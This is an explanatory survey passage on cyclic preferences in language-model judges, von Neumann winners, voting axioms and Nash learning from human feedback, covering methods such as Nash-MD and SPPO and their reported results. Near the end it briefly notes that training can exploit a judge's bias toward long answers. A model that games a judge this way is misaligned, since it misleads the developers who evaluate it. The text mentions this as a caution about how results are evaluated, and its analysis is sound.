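For the results in the last column, Huang and colleagues changed the weights of the two parts between rounds. The score had twice its normal weight in the first round and stayed above its normal weight in later rounds. The weight of the cyclic part rose from 0 in the first round to 0.29 in the second and 0.42 in the third. The best results therefore came from training mainly on the score. In the larger model, the reverse schedule, which began with only the cyclic part, reduced the win rate to 38.7%.

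### How often language model judges produce cycles

Whether a preference model is worth using depends partly on how often cycles occur in real judgments. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this for two language model judges. They took the answers of three chatbots to AlpacaEval's 805 instructions and asked each judge to compare every pair. To reduce position bias and random variation, they averaged over both orders and asked twice in each order. This is how often the judge's preferences among the three answers were not transitive:

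| the three chatbots | GPT-4-Turbo as judge | GPT-3.5-Turbo as judge |
|---|---|---|
| all clearly different in quality | 4.0% | 21.4% |
| the two weaker ones similar | 6.0% | 22.5% |
| the two stronger ones similar | 4.0% | 22.9% |
| all similar | 8.4% | 20.9% |

GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues suggest that it couldn't distinguish better answers from worse ones and that its choices mostly reflected its biases.

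GPT-4-Turbo's cycles are harder to explain. Position bias contributed to them but wasn't the only cause. They were most common when the chatbots were similar, as expected if many of the comparisons were nearly even. The count doesn't show how many of the cycles were strong, because it treats an expected winner that was preferred 49% of the time the same as one that was never preferred. According to *ELSPR* (2025), trying six prompt templates helped only a little.

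Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots, which form 1,140 triplets, and found that averaging GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all the instructions removed every cycle. A few cycles appeared when they compared each pair only once per instruction, in a random order. Rankings based on comparisons with only one chatbot still depended on which chatbot that was. Comparing all pairs and fitting a Bradley–Terry model raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, which uses human votes, from 95.0% to 96.4%.

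### Several rankings in one model

A language model's answers can vary because it follows different rankings on different occasions, like the professor whose ranking of meeting places changes daily. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested this with seven open-weight models. Each model compared all 1,225 pairs of 50 items in each of four tasks: jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Each pair appeared in four wordings and both orders, with repeated samples. Jokes are the closest of these to chatbot responses.

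Strong stochastic transitivity (SST) can be violated without a cycle. The measured violations were larger than a single score with random noise could explain, even when the wording and order stayed the same, so position bias and changes in wording can't fully explain them. Some violations were cycles in the observed majorities. For example, one model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

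Chawla and colleagues then fitted a mixture of Bradley–Terry models, each with its own scores and its own share of purely random answers. The effective number of rankings ranged from 1 to 4.9, and the mixture often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, however, the effective number rounded to 1.00. A single Bradley–Terry model can't violate SST, even with random answers mixed in, so the violations in those cases must have another cause. One possibility is that similar items are easier to compare, as in the example of Paris and Rome.

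### Human raters

None of these studies measured how often one person gives cyclic judgments of language model responses. The papers on GPM and HRC both cite Tversky's experiments as evidence that human preferences can be intransitive, but in those experiments people chose between gambles or between college applicants, and the later reanalysis weakened the evidence from the gambles.

Pooling raters' preferences can produce cycles even if each rater is perfectly consistent. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the probability of at least one such cycle approaches 1 exponentially as the number of responses grows. Cycles can still be rare. If only 1% of triplets form cycles, 20 responses will contain about 11 cyclic triplets on average. These cycles may also not affect which response is best.

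Cycles in pooled preferences matter for a chatbot that has to give everyone the same answers. But if raters fall into recognisable groups, fitting a separate reward model to each group could remove the cycles without requiring a model that can represent them.

To find cycles in one person's preferences, an experiment would have to show that person all three pairs from each of several sets of three responses, with the same question each time. It would also have to repeat each pair in both orders, with other comparisons in between, as in Tversky's experiments.

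## The von Neumann winner as a choice rule when preferences cycle

Suppose a company has to choose one of three answers for all its users, and the users' preferences form a cycle. Whichever answer it chooses, most users would prefer another. A more accurate preference model can't solve this, because it only describes the cycle. The company can instead choose at random using the von Neumann winner, a probability distribution over the answers. An answer drawn from it wins at least half the time against any of the three.

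### The comparison game

The weights come from a game. Two players each name an option without knowing what the other will name. If the first names a and the second names b, the second pays the first

P(a,b) − 1/2

This is the margin of a over b. Like log-odds, it changes sign when the options swap. The players may choose at random. If the first player names each option a with probability w(a) and the second names b, the first player's average payoff is

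sum over a of w(a) × (P(a,b) − 1/2)

A distribution w is a von Neumann winner if this sum is at least zero for every b.

John von Neumann's 1928 minimax theorem implies that every comparison matrix with finitely many options has a von Neumann winner. According to the theorem, a player who announces the best possible distribution in advance can guarantee as high an average payoff as a player who hears the opponent's distribution before choosing. The player who hears the distribution can guarantee at least zero by copying it, because any two options are then equally likely to come up in either order and their payoffs cancel. The player who announces first can therefore also guarantee at least zero, and a distribution that does so is a von Neumann winner.

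No distribution can win more than half the time against every option, because it would then also win more than half the time against itself. A von Neumann winner ties with each option to which it gives positive weight. Its payoff against itself is zero, and that payoff is a weighted average of its payoffs against those options. None of these is negative, so they must all be zero. Standard linear programming software finds the weights quickly.

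### An uneven cycle

Let P(a,b) = 0.9, P(b,c) = 0.6 and P(c,a) = 0.7. The margins around the loop are 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. The von Neumann winner gives a, b and c weights of 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and its win rate is exactly 1/2 against each:

- against a: (0.5 + 2 × 0.1 + 4 × 0.7) / 7 = 0.5
- against b: (0.9 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.4) / 7 = 0.5
- against c: (0.3 + 2 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.5) / 7 = 0.5

Option a has the best average record, winning 60% of its contests if it meets b and c equally often, compared with 55% for c and 35% for b. Yet it gets the least weight, because its record depends on beating b heavily, and the von Neumann winner only has to avoid losing on average to any option. Weight on a is a disadvantage against c, which beats a by 0.2. Only weight on b can offset this, and b beats c by just 0.1, so b needs twice as much weight as a. Weight on b is in turn a disadvantage against a, which beats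 b by 0.4. Only weight on c can offset that, and c beats a by just 0.2, so c needs twice as much weight as b. The weights on a, b and c are therefore in the ratio 1 to 2 to 4.

In any cycle of three, each option's weight is proportional to the margin between the other two, so an option can lose weight by beating another more often. If a improved its record against b from 90% to 100%, its weight would fall from 1/7 to 1/8, and c's would rise from 4/7 to 5/8. A stronger a makes c more valuable, because c is the only option that beats a.

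The three probabilities in this example add up to 2.2, which is above the limit of 2 for a population where each person has a consistent ranking. The example therefore fits a game or sport better than an election.

### From Kreweras to Dudík

Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in a 1965 volume of seminar proceedings. Fishburn (1984), in *Probabilistic Social Choice Based on Simple Voting Comparisons*, independently developed it as a voting rule. He looked for a lottery over the candidates that society likes at least as much as every other lottery. Such lotteries became known as maximal lotteries. Political scientists, economists and mathematicians rediscovered versions of the idea in the 1990s. The computer scientists Rivest and Shen (2010) rediscovered it again in *An Optimal Single-Winner Preferential Voting System Based on Game Theory*, and were surprised that it seemed to be new.

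The name "von Neumann winner" comes from Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015), in *Contextual Dueling Bandits*. They studied programs that learn by repeatedly choosing two options and seeing which one wins, as when a search engine mixes the results of two ranking methods and records the user's clicks. Earlier work had mostly assumed that one option beats all the others. When Dudík and colleagues drew sets of ranking methods from a collection of 136 and simulated users' clicks, this assumption failed more and more often as the sets grew. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the older name "minimax winner" and compute it by having one policy compete against itself. (In voting theory, "minimax" is also the name of a rule that doesn't randomise. It chooses the option whose worst defeat is smallest, which is c in the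 example.)

Kreweras and most of those who rediscovered the idea in the 1990s based the payoffs only on which option wins each pair, so a 51% majority counts as much as a 99% majority. Every cycle of three then gets equal weights. In the example, option a would beat a choice made with equal weights 57% of the time. Log-odds payoffs would give weights of about 0.12, 0.25 and 0.64, and option b would beat a choice made with those weights 52% of the time. Only payoffs proportional to P(a,b) − 1/2 guarantee an average win rate of at least half.

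The choice of payoffs also matters for efficiency. A lottery is inefficient if some other lottery is better for at least one voter and no worse for the rest. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker, in *An Analytical and Experimental Comparison of Maximal Lottery Schemes*, prove that payoffs based on margins never lead to an inefficient lottery, while every other choice of payoffs in Fishburn's family sometimes does.

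### When one option wins outright

If there is a Condorcet winner, an option a that beats every other option more than half the time, then the only von Neumann winner is the distribution that picks a with probability 1. Any distribution that puts weight on other options wins less than half the time against a, because those options lose to a more than half the time and a only ties with itself.

Under weak stochastic transitivity (WST) without ties, the top-ranked option is a Condorcet winner, so randomising is unnecessary. The same is true under the stronger conditions and for single-score models.

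Even without a Condorcet winner, some options can be ruled out. The Smith set is the smallest group whose members each beat every option outside the group, and a von Neumann winner never gives weight to an option outside this set. Suppose a von Neumann winner w did. Let an opponent also draw from w, but redraw until the option is in the set. (If w has no weight inside the set, the opponent names any member of it.) When the option drawn from w is in the set, the opponent breaks even on average, because both options then come from the same distribution. When it is outside the set, the opponent is more likely than not to win. The opponent therefore beats w overall, which contradicts the definition of a von Neumann winner.

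Rivest and Shen give an example with 100 voters and four candidates. Everyone puts D last, and the voters rank the other three like this:

| voters | ranking of the other three |
|---|---|
| 40 | A, B, C |
| 30 | B, C, A |
| 20 | C, A, B |
| 10 | C, B, A |

Suppose A beats B by 60 votes to 40, B beats C by 70 to 30, and C beats A by 60 to 40. All three beat D, so the Smith set is A, B and C. The von Neumann winner is a lottery that picks A with probability 1/2 and B and C with probability 1/4 each. A gets the highest probability because the largest majority is between B and C.

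### Uniqueness and duplicates

A matrix can have several von Neumann winners, but such matrices are rare, and an arbitrarily small change to the probabilities can always make the winner unique. If the only two options tie exactly, every mixture of them is a von Neumann winner. If an odd number of voters each rank all the options without ties, the von Neumann winner is unique, by a theorem of Laffond, Laslier and Le Breton (1997), and gives weight to an odd number of options.

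A von Neumann winner usually puts positive weight on only a few options. Dudík and colleagues computed von Neumann winners for over a million matrices from their search data. Most of these winners put weight on one or three options, fewer than 0.03% on five, and none on more than five.

Adding an exact copy of an option doesn't change the weights of the other options. If a' is a copy of a in the uneven cycle, b and c still get 2/7 and 4/7, and a and a' can share the remaining 1/7 in any way. This matters for lists of chatbot answers or computer programs, which can easily contain near-identical entries.

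### Comparison with the Borda and Copeland winners

The Borda winner is the option with the best average record, and the Copeland winner is the option that beats the most others. Here is how they compare on the uneven cycle, before and after adding a copy of a:

| | average record | options beaten | weight | average record with copy | options beaten with copy | weight with copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
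| a | 0.60 | 1 | 1/7 | 0.57 | 1 | 1/7, shared with the copy |
| b | 0.35 | 1 | 2/7 | 0.27 | 1 | 2/7 |
| c | 0.55 | 1 | 4/7 | 0.60 | 2 | 4/7 |

The Borda rule chooses a, but it chooses c if a copy of a is added, because c then has two opponents that it usually beats. The Copeland rule gives a three-way tie without the copy and chooses c with it. Someone who wanted c to win could therefore enter a copy of a.

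Bradley–Terry makes the same choice as Borda if people compare every pair equally often, because the fitted scores then rank options by their total wins. Swamy and colleagues liken reward models to the Copeland winner, but their formula for it adds up an option's payoffs, which generally gives the Borda winner. The Copeland and Borda winners agree in their example because every preference in it is either certain or exactly even.

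The von Neumann winner can give no weight even to an option that both other rules choose. Dudík and colleagues show this with five options. The first three form a cycle in which each beats the next 75% of the time. The fourth beats the second and third 60% of the time and the fifth 75% of the time, but loses to the first 75% of the time. It has the best average record and beats the most options, so both other rules choose it. But an equal mixture of the first three beats it 52% of the time and wins at least half the time against every other option, so the fourth gets no weight. Such conflicts seem uncommon in practice, since the von Neumann winner gave weight to at least one Copeland winner in over 99.9% of the search matrices.

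### The axioms

Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015), in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*, prove that maximal lotteries are the only voting rule with two consistency properties.

The first is population-consistency, which requires that if two separate groups of voters would both accept a lottery, the combined group must accept it too. Maximal lotteries satisfy this because the combined group's margins are a weighted average of the two groups' margins. If the lottery's payoff against an option is at least zero in both groups, it is also at least zero in the combined group.

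The second is composition-consistency, which concerns options so similar that every voter ranks them next to each other, such as two versions of the same proposal. Adding a version must not change the probability of any unrelated option. The versions must also split their total probability in the same proportions as if they were the only options.

The theorem assumes an unlimited supply of possible options and some technical conditions, including that small changes in the electorate can't make an entirely new lottery acceptable and that the rule almost always selects a single lottery. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) extends the theorem from fractions of an electorate to finite numbers of voters. It also shows that, in its setting, the result can fail when the supply of options is limited.

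No rule without randomisation satisfies both population-consistency and composition-consistency. Borda's rule satisfies population-consistency, but adding similar options can change its result. Several rules that always choose a Condorcet winner satisfy composition-consistency, but Young and Levenglick proved in 1978 that no such rule satisfies population-consistency without randomisation. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig therefore present maximal lotteries as one way to resolve the eighteenth-century dispute between Borda and Condorcet.

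The main alternative among random rules is random dictatorship, which draws one voter at random and adopts that voter's first choice. It satisfies population-consistency but not composition-consistency. Suppose half the voters rank a, b', b and the other half rank b, b', a. Random dictatorship chooses a or b with equal probability and never chooses b'. But the voters are evenly split between b and b', so composition-consistency requires b and b' to have equal chances.

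The case for maximal lotteries thus depends heavily on composition-consistency. It is hard to object to the requirement that similar options shouldn't affect unrelated ones, but random dictatorship meets it too. Random dictatorship fails the rule for dividing probability among the similar options, which seems less compelling. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig also prove a version of the theorem without this rule, but it requires the Condorcet winner to win whenever there is one. Random dictatorship violates this because it gives every voter's first choice some chance of winning.

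Under random dictatorship, no voter can gain by misreporting a ranking. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker show that the same holds for maximal lotteries when there is a Condorcet winner, provided voters judge lotteries by which is more likely to give the better result. Without a Condorcet winner, voters can sometimes gain. In an example with three voters and four options, a voter whose true ranking is b, d, a, c reports b, d, c, a. The lottery changes from equal chances for a, b and c to equal chances for b, c and d, which replaces the voter's third choice with their second.

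### Should a choice depend on chance?

The economist Roger Myerson objected to random voting rules because their results depend partly on something unrelated to the voters' preferences. Rivest and Shen reply that he has it "backwards", since a random rule can follow those preferences more closely. For any given set of votes, at least as many voters, on average, prefer the von Neumann winner's result as prefer any other rule's.

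This reply concerns the average before the draw. After the draw, the company may end up with b, although 90% of users would rather have a. If it always chose c, the largest majority against its choice would be 60%, which may be a better guarantee for a single important decision. Rivest and Shen also describe a version that always chooses the option with the largest weight, which is c here, but this version lacks the guarantee of winning half the time.

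The objection to randomising matters less for frequent choices. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig suggest using the rule to decide where colleagues have lunch or which song an online radio station plays next. The weights can also be shares of time or money, which involves no chance. They also note that the rule would seldom need to randomise in political elections, because most of the elections researchers have studied had a Condorcet winner.

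### Small changes near an even split

The weights can jump when a probability crosses 1/2. If P(b,c) in the uneven cycle were 0.501 instead of 0.6, the weights on a, b and c would be about 0.002, 0.333 and 0.666. If it were 0.499, c would beat both other options and get all the weight. An estimate from real data could easily be off by 0.002.

Errors in the estimated probabilities can have a large effect on which options get weight, but only a small effect on how often the chosen option wins. If every estimate is within 0.02 of the truth, and the two estimates for each pair add up to 1, the von Neumann winner of the estimated matrix wins at least 48% of the time against every option. It wins at least half the time under the estimates, and its true win rate is an average of probabilities that each differ from their estimates by at most 0.02. Dudík and colleagues prove a similar bound, with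 twice the shortfall below 50%, for estimates that need not add up to 1.

This doesn't help if the weights themselves matter. Swamy and colleagues criticise reward models because, when a population is split evenly between two options, a tiny error in the scores leads to a policy that almost always chooses one of them and leaves half the population dissatisfied. The von Neumann winner has the same problem. It always chooses an option that the preference model estimates has a 50.1% majority, and even at exactly 50% it is allowed to always choose one option. Random dictatorship would choose the two options 51% and 49% of the time for a population split 51–49, but it requires people's first choices, which a comparison matrix doesn't contain when there are three or more options.

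### Winning often and being valued highly

An option can win most comparisons and still be worth less to people on average. If 60% of users slightly prefer a to b and 40% strongly prefer b to a, then a is the Condorcet winner, but choosing b might do more good.

The same conflict can arise for one person. Brandl, Brandt and Stricker consider someone who ranks a above b above c and compares two lotteries. The first gives a or c with equal probability, and the second gives b with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. The first gives the better result with probability 1/2 and the second with probability 1/3, and they tie otherwise, so the first wins the comparison. But if the person values a at 10, b at 9 and c at 0, the first is worth 5 on average and the second is worth 6.

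Switching to a single-score model wouldn't solve this. In the 60–40 example, Bradley–Terry would also give option a the higher score, because the data record only which option each person prefers, not by how much. To account for strength of preference, the company would have to ask for ratings or find out what people would give up to get their preferred option. The von Neumann winner guarantees only that no fixed alternative would win more than half of its comparisons with the random pick, which is not a guarantee about value.

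## Nash learning from human feedback

With three candidate answers, linear programming finds the von Neumann winner easily. A language model can write far more answers than anyone could list, so developers have to train the model itself to produce the right mixture. A language model's policy is the distribution from which it samples its response to a prompt. Nash learning from human feedback first trains a preference model, then looks for the policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024), first posted in December 2023, introduced the method.

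### From preferences to a policy

Developers usually train chatbots on people's judgments by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They fit a reward model, then adjust the policy so its responses get high scores. Munos and colleagues change both steps. They suggest prompting a language model to pick the better of two answers, then training it on human comparisons to predict how often people prefer each one. The policy then learns to win these comparisons instead of getting high scores.

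P(π,π') is the probability that a response from policy π beats a response from policy π', averaged over prompts. The goal is to find the policy π with the highest minimum of P(π,π') over all π'. If two players both use this policy, neither can gain by switching, so they are in a Nash equilibrium. For each prompt, the policy's distribution over responses is the von Neumann winner.

Munos and colleagues also argue that a preference model depends less than a reward model on which comparisons developers collect. In *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2026) illustrate the reward model's dependence using Condorcet's example of three equal groups, in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. If the data omit comparisons of A with C, a reward model ranks A first. Omitting a different pair puts B or C first. A preference model learns all three probabilities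 if every pair has enough comparisons, even if some pairs have many more than others. But if the data include no comparisons of A with C, a preference model's prediction for that pair is also a guess.

### The penalty for leaving the reference policy

A preference model is most reliable for responses like those in its training data. Munos and colleagues therefore penalise a policy for moving away from a reference policy μ, usually the model before this stage of training. They measure the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

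KL(π,μ) = average of log(π(y)/μ(y)) over responses y drawn from π

If π always gives a response that μ gives 1% of the time, the divergence is log(100), or about 4.6. The players now compete over

P(π,π') − τ × KL(π,μ) + τ × KL(π',μ)

where τ sets the size of the penalty. Each player pays for its own distance from μ. Munos and colleagues prove that this game always has exactly one equilibrium, whereas the game without a penalty can have several.

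The penalty weakens the guarantee. If π* is the new equilibrium, then for every other policy π'

P(π*,π') ≥ 1/2 + τ × KL(π*,μ) − τ × KL(π',μ)

So π* wins at least half the time against any policy whose divergence from μ is no larger than its own. With τ = 0.01, a policy whose divergence is larger by 10 could beat π* up to 60% of the time.

Restricting the policy can also make RLHF and Nash learning disagree, even when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. In an example from Munos and colleagues, responses *a*, *b* and *c* have scores of 0, 2.20 and 0.69, and the policy must choose *a* twice as often as *b*. Choosing *a* two-thirds of the time and *b* one-third gives the highest average score, 0.73. But always choosing *c*, which scores 0.69, beats that mixture 50.5% of the time. A disagreement between the two methods is therefore not evidence of cyclic preferences.

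### Why self-play can go in circles

A simple way to look for the equilibrium is to let a policy compete against itself and make its more successful responses more likely. In the multiplicative weights method, each round multiplies the probability of every response y by

exp(η × P(y,π))

and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Here P(y,π) is the probability that y beats a response from the current policy, and η is the step size.

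Suppose a always beats b, b always beats c and c always beats a. The von Neumann winner chooses each a third of the time. Starting from a policy that favours a, with η = 2, the method gives:

| round | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.61 |
| 9 | 0.14 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 14 | 0.87 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| average of rounds 0 to 13 | 0.33 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

When a is common, c wins often and becomes more common. That helps b, which in turn helps a. After 14 rounds, a is again the most common, by a much larger margin than at the start. By then c would beat the policy 90% of the time.

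The average over these rounds is much better, since no response beats it more than 55% of the time. Each round changes the logarithm of the ratio of b's probability to c's by an amount proportional to 1/3 minus a's probability. When that ratio returns to its starting value, a's average probability over the intervening rounds must have been 1/3. By the same argument, b and c also average 1/3.

If the policy starts with n equally likely responses and uses the best step size, a standard theorem guarantees that after T rounds no response beats the average policy with probability greater than 1/2 + √(log(n)/(2T)). This holds for every preference matrix. For three responses and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 52.3%.

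This guarantee is much less useful for language models. If the responses aren't equally likely at the start, log(n) becomes log(1/p), where p is the response's starting probability. For a long response with a starting probability of e^(−200), a guarantee of 5 points takes 40,000 rounds, while the chatbot experiments described earlier ran for three. Developers would also have to store every past policy to sample from the average, which takes a lot of memory.

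### The Nash-MD update

Munos and colleagues designed Nash-MD so that the latest policy converges and developers can discard the earlier ones. MD stands for mirror descent, a family of methods that includes multiplicative weights. Each round has three steps:

- Mix the current policy π with the reference policy by making each response's probability proportional to π(y)^(1−ητ) × μ(y)^(ητ). Call the result m.
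- Find the probability P(y,m) that each response beats a response from m.
- Make the new probability of each response proportional to m(y) × exp(η × P(y,m)).

The mixing step pulls the policy back towards μ, which keeps it from circling outwards. In the three-response example, let μ be an even mixture and τ = 1/8, with the same starting policy and step size as before. After 14 rounds, the policy gives a, b and c probabilities of 0.34, 0.31 and 0.34.

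In each round, the divergence of the new policy from the equilibrium is at most

(1 − ητ) × (the previous divergence) + 2η²

The factor 1 − ητ comes from the pull towards μ, and 2η² allows for overshooting. Smaller steps overshoot less but also pull less. If the step size shrinks at the right rate, the divergence after T rounds is at most

8 / (τ²(T + 1))

With τ = 0.01, this bound takes about 800,000 rounds to fall to 0.1, though actual convergence can be much faster, as in the example. Lowering τ weakens the penalty and brings the equilibrium closer to the von Neumann winner, but the bound then shrinks much more slowly.

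Ordinary mirror descent on the same game also includes the pull towards μ, but it compares each response with the current policy instead of the mixture. According to Munos and colleagues, others have proved that its latest policy also converges, though at a speed that depends on the smallest probability in μ. The Nash-MD bound doesn't depend on this probability, which is tiny for a language model.

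The theorem assumes that one can adjust every response's probability separately. With a neural network, Munos and colleagues instead sample a response y from the policy and an opponent y' from the mixture, then adjust the network to make y more or less likely in proportion to

P(y,y') − 1/2 − τ × log(π(y)/μ(y))

They also choose the share β of the reference policy in the mixture separately. Setting β = 0 gives self-play, and β = 1 gives a fixed opponent. As Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) point out in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, sampling exactly from the mixture would require summing over all possible responses, so in practice the algorithm mixes the two models one token at a time. The convergence proof doesn't cover these approximations.

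### Later methods

Earlier researchers often trained two policies against each other. Swamy and colleagues proved that one policy is enough, because two identical learners in a symmetric game would make identical updates. Their method, SPO, samples several attempts from one policy and rewards each with the fraction of the others it beats. They tested SPO on simulated control tasks, not language models. It learned from fewer samples than methods based on a reward model, and it came close to the von Neumann winner when the preferences of different groups formed a cycle.

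SPPO, the method of Wu, Sun and colleagues, adapts multiplicative weights to language models. It samples responses from the current policy, estimates their win rates with a preference model and trains the next policy to satisfy

log(new probability / old probability) = η × (win rate − 1/2)

as closely as possible. With η = 1, a response that wins 70% of the time should become about 22% more likely. The exact multiplicative weights update would replace 1/2 with a term that makes the probabilities add up to 1, but computing that term requires a sum over all possible responses. As with other multiplicative weights methods, the proof is about the average policy, while developers use the latest one.

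INPO also uses self-play with a guarantee for the average policy, while in other methods the latest policy converges. ONPO is based on optimistic mirror descent, which predicts the next win rates from the change since the previous round. EGPO uses the extragradient method, which takes a trial step, measures the win rates there, then returns to the starting point and uses those win rates to take the real step. Both methods use an estimate of the opponent's next policy, which counteracts the circling. Near the even mixture in the example above, an extragradient step reduces the distance to the equilibrium by about 12%, while a plain step increases it by about 15%.

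*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains each policy against several opponents at once, which can include its own past versions. The update starts from the geometric mean of the opponents' probabilities and favours responses with a high average win rate against them. If the opponents are identical, this is multiplicative weights self-play. If the payoff is an average of pairwise win rates, the equilibrium in which all players use the same policy is also the two-player equilibrium. More opponents can make training steadier, but they don't change its goal unless judges compare more than two responses at a time.

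### Reported results

Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise online posts and used a large language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. This is how often each version of their method beat an RLHF model:

| share β of the reference policy in the opponent | win rate against RLHF |
|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% |
| 0.125 | 59.8% |
| 0.25 | 51.9% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% |
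| 0.75 | 28.4% |
| 1 (fixed opponent) | 14.8% |

Training against a mostly current opponent clearly worked better than training against a fixed one. The advantage over RLHF is less clear, because the win rate falls by 8 points and rises again by 4 between neighbouring settings. Munos and colleagues say the experiment doesn't show that their method is superior, since the two approaches used different learned models and the researchers hadn't tuned the settings. The best version beat every other model in the comparison, so there was a Condorcet winner. RLHF, self-play and the version with β = 0.5 formed a cycle, but no win rate in it was above 51.1%.

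Wu, Sun and colleagues trained two small chatbots with SPPO, using 60,000 prompts and a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo rose to 28.5% for Mistral-7B-Instruct and 38.8% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, both gains of more than 11 points.

Papers from 2025 and 2026 add further comparisons. In March 2025, the first version of *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* introduced Nash Rejection Sampling, which finds the equilibrium by maximising a reward that depends on the whole policy. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters trained this way beat its own base model 60.55% of the time. This shows that the training improved the model, but not that it worked better than RLHF. The multiplayer method reportedly beat earlier Nash methods on instruction-following benchmarks. Pásztor and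 colleagues compared their method with both RLHF and Nash learning on models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

### Does the random-ranking theorem show that rewards fail?

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* makes the theoretical case against rewards. It defines a reward as capturing a set of preferences if, for each pair of responses, the one that most people prefer has the higher reward. Without ties, such a reward exists exactly when the majority preferences contain no cycle, which is the earlier result that weak stochastic transitivity is equivalent to having a majority ranking. The paper's main theorem is about how likely cycles are.

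In the simplest version, three human labellers rank the responses independently, and every ranking is equally likely. Any three given responses then form a cycle with probability 1/18, because the labellers must hold the three rankings in Condorcet's example or their reverses. Thirty responses can be split into ten separate triplets, so the probability of at least one cycle is at least 1 − (17/18)^10, or 44%. For 300 responses, it is at least 99.7%.

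The paper extends this to the Luce model, in which each response has a positive weight λ, so responses can differ in quality. A labeller ranks the responses by repeatedly choosing a favourite from those that remain, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If all weights stay between two fixed positive limits, the probability of a cycle still approaches 1 exponentially as n grows.

However, the Luce model implies that

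P(a,b) = λ(a) / (λ(a) + λ(b))

This is the Bradley–Terry model with scores log λ, so the population's preferences have no cycles and a reward model fits them perfectly. The cycles in the theorem come from asking only a few people. If three responses have weights of 4, 2 and 1, majority votes form a cycle 2.5% of the time with three labellers, but less than 0.1% of the time with 101. If the weights are equal, cycles remain common however many labellers there are, but the majorities shrink towards 50%.

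The theorem therefore shows that the votes of a small panel will usually contain a cycle somewhere, but it does not show that a reward model misrepresents the population. If the population instead consisted of lasting groups with different rankings, as in Condorcet's example, more labellers would confirm the cycle. Finding out whether that happens with chatbot responses requires data.

Even without a cycle, RLHF can choose the wrong response. Suppose two of five labellers rank three responses a, b, c and the other three rank them c, a, b. Then c beats each of the others three votes to two, so a reward could represent the majority ranking. But a has the best average record because everyone prefers it to b, so Bradley–Terry scores it highest, while Nash learning would choose c.

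### When the equilibrium mixes responses

The paper also argues that Nash learning preserves minority preferences, because its equilibrium often mixes several responses. If there are no ties and no penalty, the equilibrium mixes responses exactly when there is no Condorcet winner. The mixture then includes at least three responses, because with only two, the one that beats the other would do better on its own.

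An equilibrium that mixes responses can still leave out part of the cycle. In one of the paper's examples, a beats b, b beats c, c beats d and d beats a. In the remaining two pairs, b beats d and c beats a. Every win has probability 2/3. The only equilibrium gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each and never uses d, although most people prefer d to a.

Under the Luce model with bounded weights, the probability of a Condorcet winner falls towards zero as the number of responses, n, grows. Apart from logarithmic factors, it falls like n^(−1/2) with three labellers, n^(−2/3) with five, and 1/n with any even number of labellers. This is true even if one response has a much higher weight than the rest.

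Small panels explain this result too. Suppose each labeller prefers one response to any given rival 90% of the time. In a panel of three, at least two labellers prefer the rival with probability 0.028, so the response loses to about three of 100 rivals on average. With 101 labellers, the response would almost certainly beat all 100. A policy trained on the small panel's votes would mix responses because of chance disagreements rather than to preserve minority views.

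### Where the gains come from

Most of the reported gains rely on a language model as the judge. If the judge and the preference model share a bias, such as favoring long answers, training can exploit it and still appear to succeed. The longer answers from some of the chatbots described earlier suggest that this risk is real. The SPPO results are less vulnerable because they include a correction for length. Wu, Sun and colleagues also report gains on the Open LLM Leaderboard, whose questions have fixed answers. Ratings by people who weren't involved in the training data would better test whether the answers had improved.

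The gains may also come from on-policy data, meaning responses sampled from the current policy during training. Self-play always uses such data, so comparing it with a method that trains once on old responses would be unfair. Wu, Sun and colleagues compared SPPO with versions of DPO and IPO that also collect new responses in every round. SPPO did better, so on-policy data can't fully explain the gains.

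That still doesn't show that handling cycles helped, because SPPO also uses a different loss. DPO trains on the gap between a winning and a losing response, and this gap can grow even if both become less likely. SPPO instead sets a target for each response. Wu, Sun and colleagues give this as a reason for its better performance, and the reason would apply equally to preferences without cycles.

To isolate the effect of cycles, one experiment described earlier kept the training method fixed and changed only the preference model. Switching from Bradley–Terry to a general preference model raised the length-corrected win rate by half a percentage point or less. This suggests that representing cycles helps little on ordinary prompts. It could help more on prompts where people's combined preferences form a cycle, but an average over all prompts would hide that.

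### Matching the spread of preferences

People sometimes want a chatbot to express views on a question in proportion to how many people hold them. A Nash equilibrium doesn't generally do this, but Munos and colleagues give an example with three nearly equal groups in which the equilibrium gives each response a probability close to 1/3, and these probabilities change smoothly as the groups change in size. A policy that maximizes the score from a reward model would choose one response every time.

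Less even groups give a different result. Suppose 45% of people rank the responses A, B, C, another 30% rank them B, C, A, and the remaining 25% rank them C, A, B. Pásztor and colleagues' formula for this kind of cycle gives:

| | share who rank it first | probability at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% |
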